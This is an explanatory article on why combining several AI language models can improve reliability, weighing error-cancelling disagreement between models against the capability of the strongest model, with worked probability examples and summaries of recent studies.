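# Why combining AI models improves reliability: disagreement between models or the capability of one

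## What a multi-model system is and what its gain is measured against

A multi-model system gets answers from two or more AI models and produces one result from them. Most of these models are large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers combine models partly to save money, by giving easy questions to cheap models, and partly to catch mistakes, by comparing the first answer with a second or third. Such a system is often more reliable than one model run once. Researchers disagree about why, in large part because they compare the system with different things.

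The system's members are the models whose answers go into the result. When their answers conflict, an adjudicator has to decide between them. The adjudicator can be a model, a person or a mechanical test, such as running code.

### Five designs and one question

In a hypothetical example, three models are asked how a price changes overall if a shop cuts it by 20% and later raises the reduced price by 20%. The final price is 4% lower than the original, since 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, but it is easy to answer "unchanged" by mistake. Models A and C answer "4% lower", and model B answers "unchanged".

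In a majority vote, a program sends the question to all three models, counts the answers and returns the most common one, here "4% lower". No model reads what another wrote. If B and C had both made the tempting mistake, the vote would have returned their wrong answer, however good A's working was.

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. It scores the models for each question, often with a small classifier trained on past results, and sends the question to the model with the best score. If it picks A, the user gets the right answer with little more computation than a single run. If it picks B, the system has no way to show that A would have answered differently. A router may use several models over many questions, but only one model answers each question. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) therefore classes routing as combination before the models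 run, and voting and cascades as methods that work on finished answers.

A cascade tries the models in order, usually from cheap to expensive. Suppose B goes first and answers "unchanged". The cascade that *RouterEval* (2025) describes stops there if the answer meets a quality threshold and otherwise passes the question to a larger model. Sending a question on for closer examination is called escalation. Disagreement can also trigger escalation. In that case, the system runs B and C first, and runs A only if their answers differ.

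In mixture-of-agents, A, B and C each answer the question, and another model reads the question and their three answers before writing its own. It may adopt the majority answer, adopt B's answer, or redo the sum. Developers can stack several of these layers, with the models in each layer reading the answers from the previous one.

In a debate, each model answers, receives the others' answers, and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote or a judge determines the final answer. B may use the multiplication in A's answer to correct its own, but A and C may also switch to B's mistake.

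Debate also takes a lot of computation. With *K* members and *T* rounds, it needs about *K* × *T* model calls, and from the second round on, each member also reads its peers' answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) converts this total into an equivalent number of single answers, *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens (the word fragments in which providers count text) in one question and its answer. For three members, two rounds and an answer as long as the question, the formula gives 9, so the fair comparison for that debate is one model that answers nine times.

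A vote, a router or a cascade can only return an answer that some member gave. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed the oracle accuracy, which is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. The co-failure rate is the share that every member gets wrong. A model that reads the members' answers and then writes its own, as in mixture-of-agents, can in principle exceed the oracle accuracy.

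### An everyday example

Perplexity, an AI search company, sells individual users a multi-model system called Model Council, which launched on 5 February 2026 according to LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026). The user picks three models and asks one question. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, each model answers independently, and a synthesiser then arranges the results in a table of agreements, divergences and points that only one model raised. The technology news site CIOL gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples of members at launch, and describes the synthesiser as a separate model that resolves conflicts where it can and leaves the others visible. The design is close to a one-layer mixture-of-agents, except that the user settles whatever the synthesiser leaves open. Microsoft's Copilot assistant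 has a feature of the same name, which runs a GPT and a Claude research agent on the same question, keeps both reports whole and adds a summary of where they differ.

Perplexity's launch post promised a "more accurate, higher-confidence answer". In *Why consensus is not verification*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Engelland says instead that the product is valuable because users can take disagreement between the models as a sign to slow down. A system could have either benefit without the other.

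### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system gets right. Reliability is broader. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changes in wording or tools, predictability (whether users can judge from the system's confidence when it is right) and safety (how much harm its failures cause).

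Their measure of consistency can differ widely between agents with the same accuracy. For each task they take the success rate *p* over several runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over the tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the owner of the consistent agent can find out which tasks not to give it.

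Predictability matters most when a system may decline to answer. Its performance then has to be measured by both its accuracy on the questions it answers and the share of questions it answers. Either measure alone is easy to inflate. For example, a system can reach a high accuracy by answering only trivial questions. Suppose three models agree on 70 of 100 questions, and their shared answer is right on 66 of those. A system that answers only when they agree has an accuracy of 94% on 70% of the questions, and a person can answer the other 30. This may be very useful even if no way of combining the three models is more accurate than the best of them across all 100 questions.

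Single models have become more reliable only slowly. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents, using tools over several steps. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing and file handling. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 airline tasks from it that had passed a check for errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, injected tool failures and asked the agents to rate their own confidence.

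Accuracy climbed steadily over that period. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's online summary of the results reports that every model solved substantially more tasks in at least one of several runs than in all of them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. For most models on τ-bench, discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence improved the remainder no more than discarding answers at random would have.

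The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them very small, with a single software set-up for each, and the overall score depends on how the researchers chose to weight its parts. Rabanser and colleagues also concede that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. If a model's own confidence is a poor guide to its errors, disagreement with another model might be a better one, but the experiments did not test combinations of models. The researchers list voting and debate among the open problems, and warn that models with shared training data may fail together.

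### Four baselines

The gain of a multi-model system is its accuracy minus that of a baseline, so readers can't interpret the gain unless they know the baseline. In its post, Perplexity does not specify the baseline for "more accurate", and there are at least four possibilities.

One run of an average member is the easiest baseline to beat. A system that beats it does better than picking a member at random, but a user who knew which member was best could also do so by using only that member.

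One run of the best single model, the member with the highest accuracy when used alone, is a harder baseline to beat. Evaluators should choose that member using separate questions, since the top scorer on the test questions may owe some of its lead to luck. Even then, the system has usually used several runs to the baseline's one.

Repeated sampling of the best single model answers that objection. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates text, and takes the most frequent answer. This method is also known as self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it can work even for a model that gets a question right in only 30% of its attempts, because the right answer is still the most frequent if the right attempts all give the same value and the wrong ones are spread across many. In its example, taking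 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

When a model writes or chooses the final answer, this adjudicator working alone is an important baseline, because it might have solved the problem without reading any other attempts. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) includes a condition in which the aggregating model sees only the problem.

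An invented example shows how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. Three member models have accuracies of 60%, 66% and 78%. A fourth, stronger model reads their answers and writes the final one, and the system gets 81% of the questions right.

| Baseline | Accuracy of the baseline | Gain of the system (81%) |
|---|---|---|
| One run of an average member | 68% | +13 points |
| One run of the best single model | 78% | +3 points |
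| Repeated sampling of the best single model | 83% | −2 points |
| Adjudicator working alone | 85% | −4 points |

All four rows describe the same system on the same questions. A developer could truthfully advertise a 13-point gain even though the three members make the fourth model worse.

Published results show much the same pattern. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), the best single model averaged 55.6% across several datasets, while a majority vote among the models averaged 52.2%. A trained program that weighed the answers by features such as their similarity in meaning reached 60.3%. Self-consistency reached 54.6%, below a single run of the best model, so repeated sampling is not always the harder baseline to beat.

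Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies of systems in which several model instances exchange messages. In 123 comparisons, such a system beat a single run and was also compared with a sampled baseline. In 53 of these, the gain disappeared or became a loss against the sampled baseline. Results published by Choi and colleagues in 2025 show this pattern. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single run scored 67.0% and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, while a plain vote over the same five agents' opening answers scored 74.7% with less computation than the debate.

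This evidence is stronger against communication than against mixing models, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a vote among different models as a baseline without communication. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, found that debate and mixture-of-agents did slightly better than self-consistency. Each method could use up to about 20 times the computation of one run, and the best configurations reached 68.7% for self-consistency, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents.

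The fourth baseline can also reverse a conclusion. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, gave one adjudicator 100 questions that draw on several documents. It scored 9.3 points higher with answers from two different models than with one answer shown twice. But when it saw the same pairs of different answers, its score changed by −3.0 points compared with working alone, with an uncertainty interval from −9.0 to +3.0. It is therefore unclear whether the adjudicator needed any answers at all.

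### Three explanations

In another of Kim's experiments, on 200 questions, the adjudicator alone got 46.5% right. Its score fell to 41.5% when it was given answers from three weaker models and rose to 62.0% with answers from three stronger ones. The cause of the 15.5-point gain is unclear. The stronger models may have corrected one another's errors, or one of them may have been able to reach 62% by itself. They could also reason at much greater length, with an output limit of 65,536 tokens against 1,024 for the weaker models.

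These possibilities correspond to three explanations of why multi-model systems do well. One is that the models err on different questions, so a disagreement between them signals a likely error and prompts a closer look at the question. Another is that the gain comes from the capability of the strongest model in the system, whether that is a member whose answers prevail or the adjudicator that makes the final decision. The third is that the gain comes from extra computation, because several attempts at a question beat one, and a single model given the same amount of computation would have improved about as much.

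They can all be true of the same system. Suppose a cascade sends a question to a stronger model whenever two cheap models disagree. The disagreement determines which questions are escalated, the stronger model answers them, and the system spends more on them than on questions where the cheap models agree.

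## The case for disagreement between models

On this view, a second model is worth adding because it fails on different questions from the first. Different errors can help a system in two ways, each of which needs its own evidence. In cancellation, a vote or an average outweighs mistakes that only some models make, without anyone examining the disagreement. In escalation, the system sends questions on which the models disagree to an adjudicator, so it depends on the adjudicator's judgment.

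### How errors cancel in a vote

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument that errors cancel out in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists the premises of his theorem: the choice is between two options, the majority decides, and the voters are competent and independent. Competent means right more often than wrong, and independent means that one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely.

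Suppose three models each have an independent 80% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%, since any of the three could be the one that fails. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 89.6%. With five such models, it would be 94.2%. With three models at 40%, it would be only 35.2%, because voting lowers accuracy when each model is more likely to be wrong than right.

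Here the vote gains 9.6 points over the best single model, since all the members are equally good. When some members are more accurate than others, independent errors may not be enough for the vote to beat the best one. The three members in the earlier example, with accuracies of 60%, 66% and 78%, would reach 76.1% by majority vote if their errors were fully independent, which is 8 points better than the average member and 2 points worse than the best.

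Condorcet's calculation doesn't require different models, either. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that repeated answers from one model, with the same prompt and settings, satisfy the independence premise exactly. If a model answers a question correctly in 80% of its runs, a majority vote over three runs is correct 89.6% of the time, the same as for three independent models that are each 80% accurate. But if it answers a two-option question correctly in only 40% of its runs, adding runs makes the wrong answer increasingly certain to win the vote. The argument for adding a different model starts with questions like this one.

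*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can together correctly answer a question that each would get wrong alone. Suppose the right answer is 12. One model answers 12 in 40% of its runs and 15 in 50%. The other answers 12 in 40% and 18 in 50%. Over many runs, the most common answer from either model alone is wrong. If the models contribute equal numbers of answers to a shared vote, 12 gets 40%, while 15 and 18 get at most 30% each. The effect requires the models to prefer different wrong answers, so it cannot occur on a question with only two options.

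### Averages and votes

For numerical answers, the contribution of disagreement has an exact formula. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied groups of neural networks whose outputs are averaged into one, and showed that

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of the members,

where the spread is the average squared distance between each member's output and the group's average.

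Suppose two models forecast 4 and 8, and the true value is 7. Their average is 6, which has a squared error of 1. The models' individual squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Each forecast is 2 away from the average forecast, so the spread, measured as the mean squared distance, is 4. Subtracting this spread from the models' average squared error gives 5 − 4 = 1, the squared error of the average forecast.

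Each member's error is its distance from the group's average plus the average's distance from the truth. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross terms add up to zero across the members because distances above the average balance distances below it. The members' average squared error therefore equals their spread plus the squared error of the group's average.

Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the members' average squared error. If the members' errors stay the same, more disagreement always makes the average forecast more accurate. But the average forecast isn't guaranteed to match the best single model. In the example, the forecast of 8 and the average both have a squared error of 1. If the truth had been 8, that forecast would have been perfect and the average would have had a squared error of 4, even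 though the spread would have been the same.

The formula holds for squared errors and an ordinary average, where a forecast that is too low and one that is too high offset each other. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that researchers often wrongly cite the formula as the reason all combinations of models work. When models vote on a right-or-wrong question, a wrong answer has no size or direction, so errors can't offset each other in this way, and the majority decides the result. Wood and colleagues show that the effect of disagreement on such questions depends on which answers are correct.

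Brown and Kuncheva (2010) show in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles* that the error of a majority vote equals the average error of the members, minus "good" diversity, plus "bad" diversity. Disagreement is good when the majority overrules a wrong answer and bad when it overrules a correct one. The table gives two invented cases in which three members each get six of ten questions right.

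| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Vote is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good diversity | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Bad diversity | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 of 10 |

In both cases the members have an average error of 40% and split two to one on six questions. Voting on those questions lowers the overall error by 20 percentage points in the first case and raises it by 20 in the second. So a developer who measures only how often the members disagree can't tell whether voting will help.

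### Disagreement as a warning

Escalation uses the same splits differently, by keeping the unanimous answers and working further on the other questions. Condorcet's three independent models, each 80% accurate, all agree on 52% of the questions, and their shared answer is right 98.5% of the time. They split on the other 48%, where the majority is right only 80% of the time. A plain vote returns the majority's answer in both cases, so it makes no use of this difference.

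Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement between models as a warning of error. By their formula, the models' average squared error is at least as large as the spread of their predictions. Strong disagreement is therefore proof of error, and a program can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers. They trained five small networks to reproduce a simple curve. At each step, the program looked at 800 random inputs, found the one on which the networks disagreed most, and added its true value to the training data. The networks learned the curve with clearly lower error than when the program chose inputs at random. Krogh and Vedelsby also note that networks that agree may all be wrong.

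In an invented example, language models A and B answer 1,000 questions, each with one correct answer. They agree on 800, and 760 of those shared answers are right. On the 200 questions where they disagree, A is right on 110, B on 70 and neither on 20. An adjudicator examines only those 200 and gets 160 right. The combined system therefore answers 920 questions correctly, compared with 870 for A alone, but it misses the 40 errors that the models share.

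A alone gets 760 + 110 = 870 questions right, or 87%, and B gets 760 + 70 = 830, or 83%. The system gets 760 + 160 = 920, or 92%, which is 5 points better than the best single model. Errors cancelling out in a vote can't explain this gain, because two models that disagree produce a tie. If A's answer wins every tie, the system scores the same 87% as A.

Disagreement between the models greatly reduces the number of questions the adjudicator has to review. A is wrong on 45% of the 200 contested questions and 5% of the other 800, so by reviewing a fifth of the questions, the adjudicator sees 90 of A's 130 errors. To improve on A, it must get more than 110 of the 200 right. Actual adjudicators may not manage this, and this one might have scored 92% or more by answering all 1,000 questions itself.

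The 40 questions on which A and B give the same wrong answer are not escalated, so even a perfect adjudicator, which would correct the 20 questions on which they give different wrong answers, could bring the system only to 96%. Both models fail on 60 questions in this example, whereas they would both fail on about 22 (13% × 17% of 1,000) if their errors were independent. Escalation can therefore improve accuracy even when the models' errors overlap considerably, but each additional question on which they give the same wrong answer adds an error that nobody will check.

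### A second model's surprise

In practice, disagreement between models has to give a better warning than one from the first model alone. Gorbett and Jana (2026) test this directly in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. They argue that a model's own uncertainty is least useful for confident errors, where it assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. A second model might assign that answer a low probability.

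Their method does not need a second answer. One model, the generator, answers the question. The other, the verifier, only reads the question and the answer, which costs much less than writing. At each token of the answer, the verifier's output includes a probability for the token that the generator actually wrote. The method takes the logarithms of these probabilities, averages them, reverses the sign and exponentiates the result:

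surprise = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ the verifier's probability for token *t*. For an answer of one token, this is simply 1 divided by the probability. If the verifier assigns a probability of 0.5 to the generator's choice of "C" on a multiple-choice question, the surprise is 2. If it assigns 0.01, the surprise is 100. Gorbett and Jana call the measure cross-model perplexity. From the same reading they compute the verifier's entropy, which measures how widely its probabilities are spread over possible tokens, whichever token the generator wrote.

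The experiments used seven small open models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion, Gemma-3 with 270 million, and Mistral and OLMo-3 with 7 billion each. The models answered up to 2,000 questions per data set in pairs. In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the generator.

The main measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a signal is higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the verifier's surprise averaged 0.73 over 15 pairs, against 0.59 for the generator's own entropy, and did better in most pairs. When OLMo answered and Llama-3-8B verified, surprise was about nine times as high on questions that only OLMo got wrong as on the rest,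 while OLMo's own entropy hardly differed between the two groups. This is good evidence that a second model can expose confident errors.

Gorbett and Jana attribute the result to differences between the models rather than to the verifier's greater capability. On MMLU, they found that AUROC barely correlated with the accuracy gap between verifier and generator (ρ = 0.12, *p* = 0.71). Some of the highest AUROCs came from models of similar size but different families, such as 0.90 for OLMo with Qwen-7B as verifier.

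Their detailed results support this explanation less well than the correlation suggests. The correlation matches the 13 pairs whose accuracies differ by more than 5 points, which leaves out two nearly equal pairs that scored only 0.58 each. Including them raises the correlation to about 0.32, still too weak to distinguish from chance with so few pairs. More importantly, a competent verifier seems to matter a great deal on MMLU, even if the size of its lead over the generator does not. The eleven pairs with Qwen-7B or Llama-3-8B as verifier, the two most accurate models on MMLU, scored between 0.69 and 0.90, while the four with a weaker verifier scored between 0.56 and 0.58. For both small models with a larger sibling, the sibling was also a better verifier than the large model from the other family.

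On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the method did worse. When the models had a relevant text to read, surprise averaged 0.66, the generator's own entropy 0.73 and the verifier's entropy 0.74. Without the text, the generator's own entropy was best, at 0.78 against 0.75 for surprise. The accuracy gap did matter with the text (ρ = 0.63, *p* = 0.03). Gorbett and Jana suggest that a verifier needs knowledge that the generator lacks, and that a model of the same size may lack the same facts. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral, which was almost equally accurate, surprise scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85.

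For comparison, Gorbett and Jana tested a more literal kind of disagreement by having the verifier write its own answer and checking whether the two answers matched. On pairs with accuracy gaps above 5 points, this scored about the same as surprise on MMLU (0.76) but much higher on the GSM8K mathematics problems (0.90 against 0.62). Part of that lead reflects strong verifiers, since Qwen-7B solves 90% of these problems and a mismatch with its answer usually means an error. But Llama-1B, which solves only 37%, still scored 0.79 as a check on the smallest Qwen model. This is probably because two models rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so a match is strong evidence that the answer is correct even when neither model is reliable. Asking the verifier outright whether the answer was correct scored 0.52 on MMLU, barely better than chance.

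### Escalation to a stronger model

Gorbett and Jana also use surprise to choose which questions to send to the second model for a new answer. They measure how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closes, averaged over every possible share of questions sent. On MMLU, surprise scored 0.80 and the generator's own entropy scored 0.55, again for pairs with gaps above 5 points.

The paper describes 0 as the score of random selection, but its formula gives random selection 0.5. Sending a random 30% of the questions to the stronger model closes 30% of the gap on average, and the average over all shares from 0 to 100% is one half. The generator's own entropy was therefore hardly better than random selection, while surprise was considerably better. However, much of the improvement in accuracy came from the second model being stronger.

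Both effects contribute to the accuracy of OLMo and Qwen-7B, one of the best pairs. OLMo alone is right on 56% of the MMLU questions and Qwen-7B on 72%. Random selection would average about 64%, and selection by surprise averages about 70%. Using Qwen-7B half the time therefore adds 8 points to OLMo's score, and disagreement adds roughly 6 more. Using Qwen-7B for every question is more accurate still, at 72%, so for this pair the benefit of disagreement is mostly lower cost.

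A few pairs did better than that. The score was 1.03 when Llama-3-8B took over questions from OLMo on MMLU, and 1.16 when it took over questions from Mistral on GSM8K. A score above 1 means the combination was on average more accurate than the stronger model alone. The weaker model must have been right on some questions that the stronger one got wrong, and routing by surprise must have left enough of those questions with the weaker model. Neither capability nor random selection can produce this result by itself. However, the accuracy gaps in these two pairs were only about 5 and 7 points, and dividing by such a small gap makes the score unstable.

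### Switching models when the first is inconsistent

ModelSwitch, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, uses inconsistency among one model's answers as the warning. A developer sets a total number of answers, say 16, and divides it equally between the models, with the strongest model going first. With two models, the first answers eight times. If all eight answers are the same, the system returns that answer and stops. Otherwise the second model also answers eight times, and a weighted vote over all 16 answers decides the result. The vote gives more weight to models that are more consistent and to models with better past results.

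The rule rests on a pattern Chen and colleagues found in six models on two sets of mathematics problems. A model was usually right when it gave the same answer in most of 16 attempts and usually wrong when its answers scattered. The check misses wrong answers that a model repeats consistently. A second model's surprise might catch these confident errors, so the two kinds of warning could complement each other.

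ModelSwitch reached 79.7% on the mathematics benchmark MathBench using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024, with a limit of 16 answers. Repeated sampling with the same limit reached 75.3% for Gemini and 72.7% for GPT-4o mini. ModelSwitch also beat repeated sampling of the better model on the other five benchmarks, and it used 34% fewer answers than the limit allowed. On the harder test MMLU-Pro, a version with three models reached 63.2%. Chen and colleagues report a 10-point gain there, but over a single run of the best model rather than repeated sampling.

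The comparison that best supports the disagreement view uses two smaller models. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B together reached 75% on MathBench with 48 answers, while Gemma alone reached 73.7% with 512. The difference is small and comes from one benchmark, but Gemma alone scored lower even with more than ten times as many answers.

In the two-model version, the gain in accuracy comes from cancellation, while calling the second model only when needed saves money. If the first model gives the same answer eight times, the system can skip the second model, whose eight answers could at best tie with the first model's, and the tie goes to the first model. Chen and colleagues prove that stopping early therefore never changes the result, so the system is exactly as accurate as one that always collects eight answers from each model and counts them.

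### Why more advisers mean more dissent

Sasahara and colleagues show why disagreement among twenty models isn't a better warning than disagreement between two, even if the latter is useful. They return to Condorcet's setting, with independent advisers of equal accuracy and two possible answers, and ask how often a user will see at least two votes on each side, which they call visible dissent.

If 20 advisers are each independently right 90% of the time, all 20 are right with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and exactly one is wrong with probability 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or 27%. On about 61% of questions, there are at least two advisers on each side, yet the majority is right on more than 99.999% of all questions. If a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement, the advisers disagree on 88% of questions. As the number of advisers grows, the probability of disagreement approaches 1 for any accuracy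 short of perfect.

If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, dissent becomes more likely than a correct majority once there are enough advisers. This takes 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and 6 at 60%. The 80% threshold comes from comparing how fast two probabilities shrink as advisers are added. If each of *K* advisers is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like *p* raised to the power *K*, and the chance of a wrong majority like 2√(*pq*) raised to the same power. These rates are equal when *p* = 4*q*, which gives *p* = 0.8.

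Escalating every question on which anyone dissents is therefore a poor rule for a system with many members. With the 20 advisers above, it would escalate nearly nine questions in ten, almost all of which the majority has already answered correctly. The margin of the vote is much more informative. In this model, a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability *p*^*d* / (*p*^*d* + *q*^*d*). Fourteen advisers at 70% have a majority accuracy of 93.8% before anyone sees the votes. After a vote of 8 to 6, the probability that the majority is right falls to 84.5%, so a closer look is reasonable. An 18 to 2 vote among the 20 advisers at 90% leaves practically no doubt, even though two advisers dissent.

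Sasahara and colleagues suspect that people who see advisers disagree will trust a correct majority too little, but they have not yet tested this on users. They also stress that real AI advisers are rarely independent or equally accurate. In their simulations, correlated errors made advisers disagree less often and all be wrong at once more often. Agreement among many models can therefore come from shared mistakes, which a user cannot detect from the votes alone.

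## The case for the capability of a single model

On the capability view, a multi-model system is reliable mainly because of its strongest model, which may serve as a member or as an adjudicator that can select a good answer or produce its own. Weaker members mostly add noise, because they seldom get right what the strongest model gets wrong, and their wrong answers can outvote it or lead it to a wrong answer. A developer who accepts this view would drop the weaker models and spend the money on the strongest one.

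### How two weak models outvote a strong one

Suppose that one model is right on 90% of two-option questions, that two others are right on 60% each, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote differs from the strong model's answer only when both weak models disagree with it. Over 1,000 questions, the weak models outvote a correct answer 144 times (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) and a wrong one 36 times (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6). The vote therefore scores 79.2%, almost 11 percentage points less than the strong model alone.

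The same reasoning gives a general condition. If the strong model's accuracy is *p* and the others' are *q*₁ and *q*₂, the vote beats the strong model only when (1 − *p*)*q*₁*q*₂ is larger than *p*(1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂), or

[*q*₁/(1 − *q*₁)] × [*q*₂/(1 − *q*₂)] > *p*/(1 − *p*).

Each fraction is a model's odds, the number of right answers it gives for each wrong one. The strong model's odds are 9 and the weak models' are 1.5 each, so the left side is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is less than 9. Both weak models would need an accuracy above 75% to help. At 80%, they would raise the system's accuracy to 92.8%.

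Shared errors lower the vote's accuracy further. If the two weak models always gave the same answer, they would always decide the vote, and it would score 60%. A weighted vote could stop them from outvoting the strong model. But in the example with independent errors, the strong model is right four times out of five even when both weak models disagree with it, so the best weighting would ignore them and calling them would not improve the answer.

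### Six answers from the best model

Mixture-of-agents became popular as a way to pool the strengths of different models. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that a system built only from open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. On this benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer by GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for answer length. The score therefore measures how often the judge model selects a system's answer and does not directly measure whether the answer is correct.

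Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether mixing different models was responsible for the system's performance. They rebuilt the system with the same six open models. Each model answered once, then one of them, Qwen1.5-110B, read the six answers and wrote the final one. They then replaced the six models' answers with six answers from the best model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and changed nothing else. They call this version Self-MoA.

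The mixture scored 59.1% and Self-MoA 65.7%, with seven model calls each. The mixture's members scored between 25.4% and 53.1% on their own, with WizardLM the highest, so the mixture gave the adjudicator much weaker answers on average. A three-layer mixture reached 65.4%, but it needed 13 calls. Li and colleagues also tried an adjudicator that picks the most consistent of the six answers instead of writing a new one. Six WizardLM answers still scored higher than the mixture's, 60.2% to 53.8%, so their advantage didn't depend on how the adjudicator used them.

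This is good evidence that weak members can make a combination worse, but the capability of one model doesn't explain the whole result. Self-MoA scored 65.7%, 12.6 points more than a single WizardLM answer, and the adjudicator alone scored 43.9%.

The adjudicator's capability seems to matter too. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, replacing the adjudicator Qwen1.5-110B with the stronger GPT-4o raised the mixture from 9.06 to 9.39 and Self-MoA from 9.13 to 9.52. Replacing the mixed members with WizardLM added only about 0.1. However, Li and colleagues don't give a score for GPT-4o alone, so its results may have owed little to the answers it read. The adjudicator's score alone was the decisive baseline in the adjudicator experiments described earlier.

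### When each model has its own speciality

The six models in that test were generalists of unequal quality. Li and colleagues also tested three small models with different strengths, a case that should suit mixing better. Qwen2-7B is the best of the three on a corrected set of 3,000 MMLU questions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is the best on CRUX, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions, and Qwen2-Math-7B is the best on the MATH competition problems. Li and colleagues compared 13 mixtures, each with six answers and Qwen2-7B as adjudicator, against six answers from the specialist for each benchmark.

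| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, one run | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| The 13 mixtures | 65.4–68.9% | 37.0–47.0% | 61.2–67.6% |
| Six answers from the specialist, Qwen2-7B as adjudicator | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Specialist as both member and adjudicator | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture did worse than a single run of the specialist, partly because the adjudicator is poor at both subjects. On MATH, it lowered the score even when all six answers came from the specialist. On MMLU, where the adjudicator is the specialist, 11 of the 13 mixtures beat its single run, although the other two models were 5 and 12 points weaker. But the best of these mixtures did no better than combining six answers from the specialist.

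Li and colleagues report that Self-MoA scores an average of 3.8 points higher than the best mixture on these benchmarks, 63.8% against 60.0%. In that comparison, the specialist also adjudicates for Self-MoA. When Qwen2-7B adjudicates for both, the difference is 2.7 points, so more than a quarter of the reported advantage comes from a better adjudicator.

Self-MoA also benefited from someone choosing the right specialist for each benchmark, which the mixtures did not need. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by treating the three benchmarks as one stream of questions of unknown origin and using the model with the highest average, DeepSeek-Coder, for all of them. Self-MoA with six of its answers scored 59.7%. Two of the 13 mixtures did better, but by less than half a point.

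### Quality and diversity

To find out what makes a set of answers useful, Li and colleagues varied the mixtures and the randomness of the models' answers, which gave them about 70 sets of six answers for each benchmark. They measured the quality *q* of a set as the average accuracy of the models behind it. For its diversity *d* they used the Vendi Score, which estimates how many really different answers a set contains. It is 1 if all six are identical and 6 if they have nothing in common. They then fitted the equation

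accuracy of the system = *αq* + *βd* + *γ*,

with *q* and *d* in standard deviations so that the two coefficients are comparable.

| | Quality (*α*) | Diversity (*β*) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

On CRUX, for example, a one-standard-deviation increase in a set's quality is associated with a 4.5-point increase in system accuracy, compared with 1.4 points for the same increase in diversity. Quality has the larger coefficient on all three benchmarks. On MMLU and CRUX, the equation also fits better when the quality measure gives extra weight to the strongest models in the set, as one would expect if the system's accuracy depends mainly on those models. On MATH, the extra weight makes the fit slightly worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the adjudicator's weakness at mathematics.

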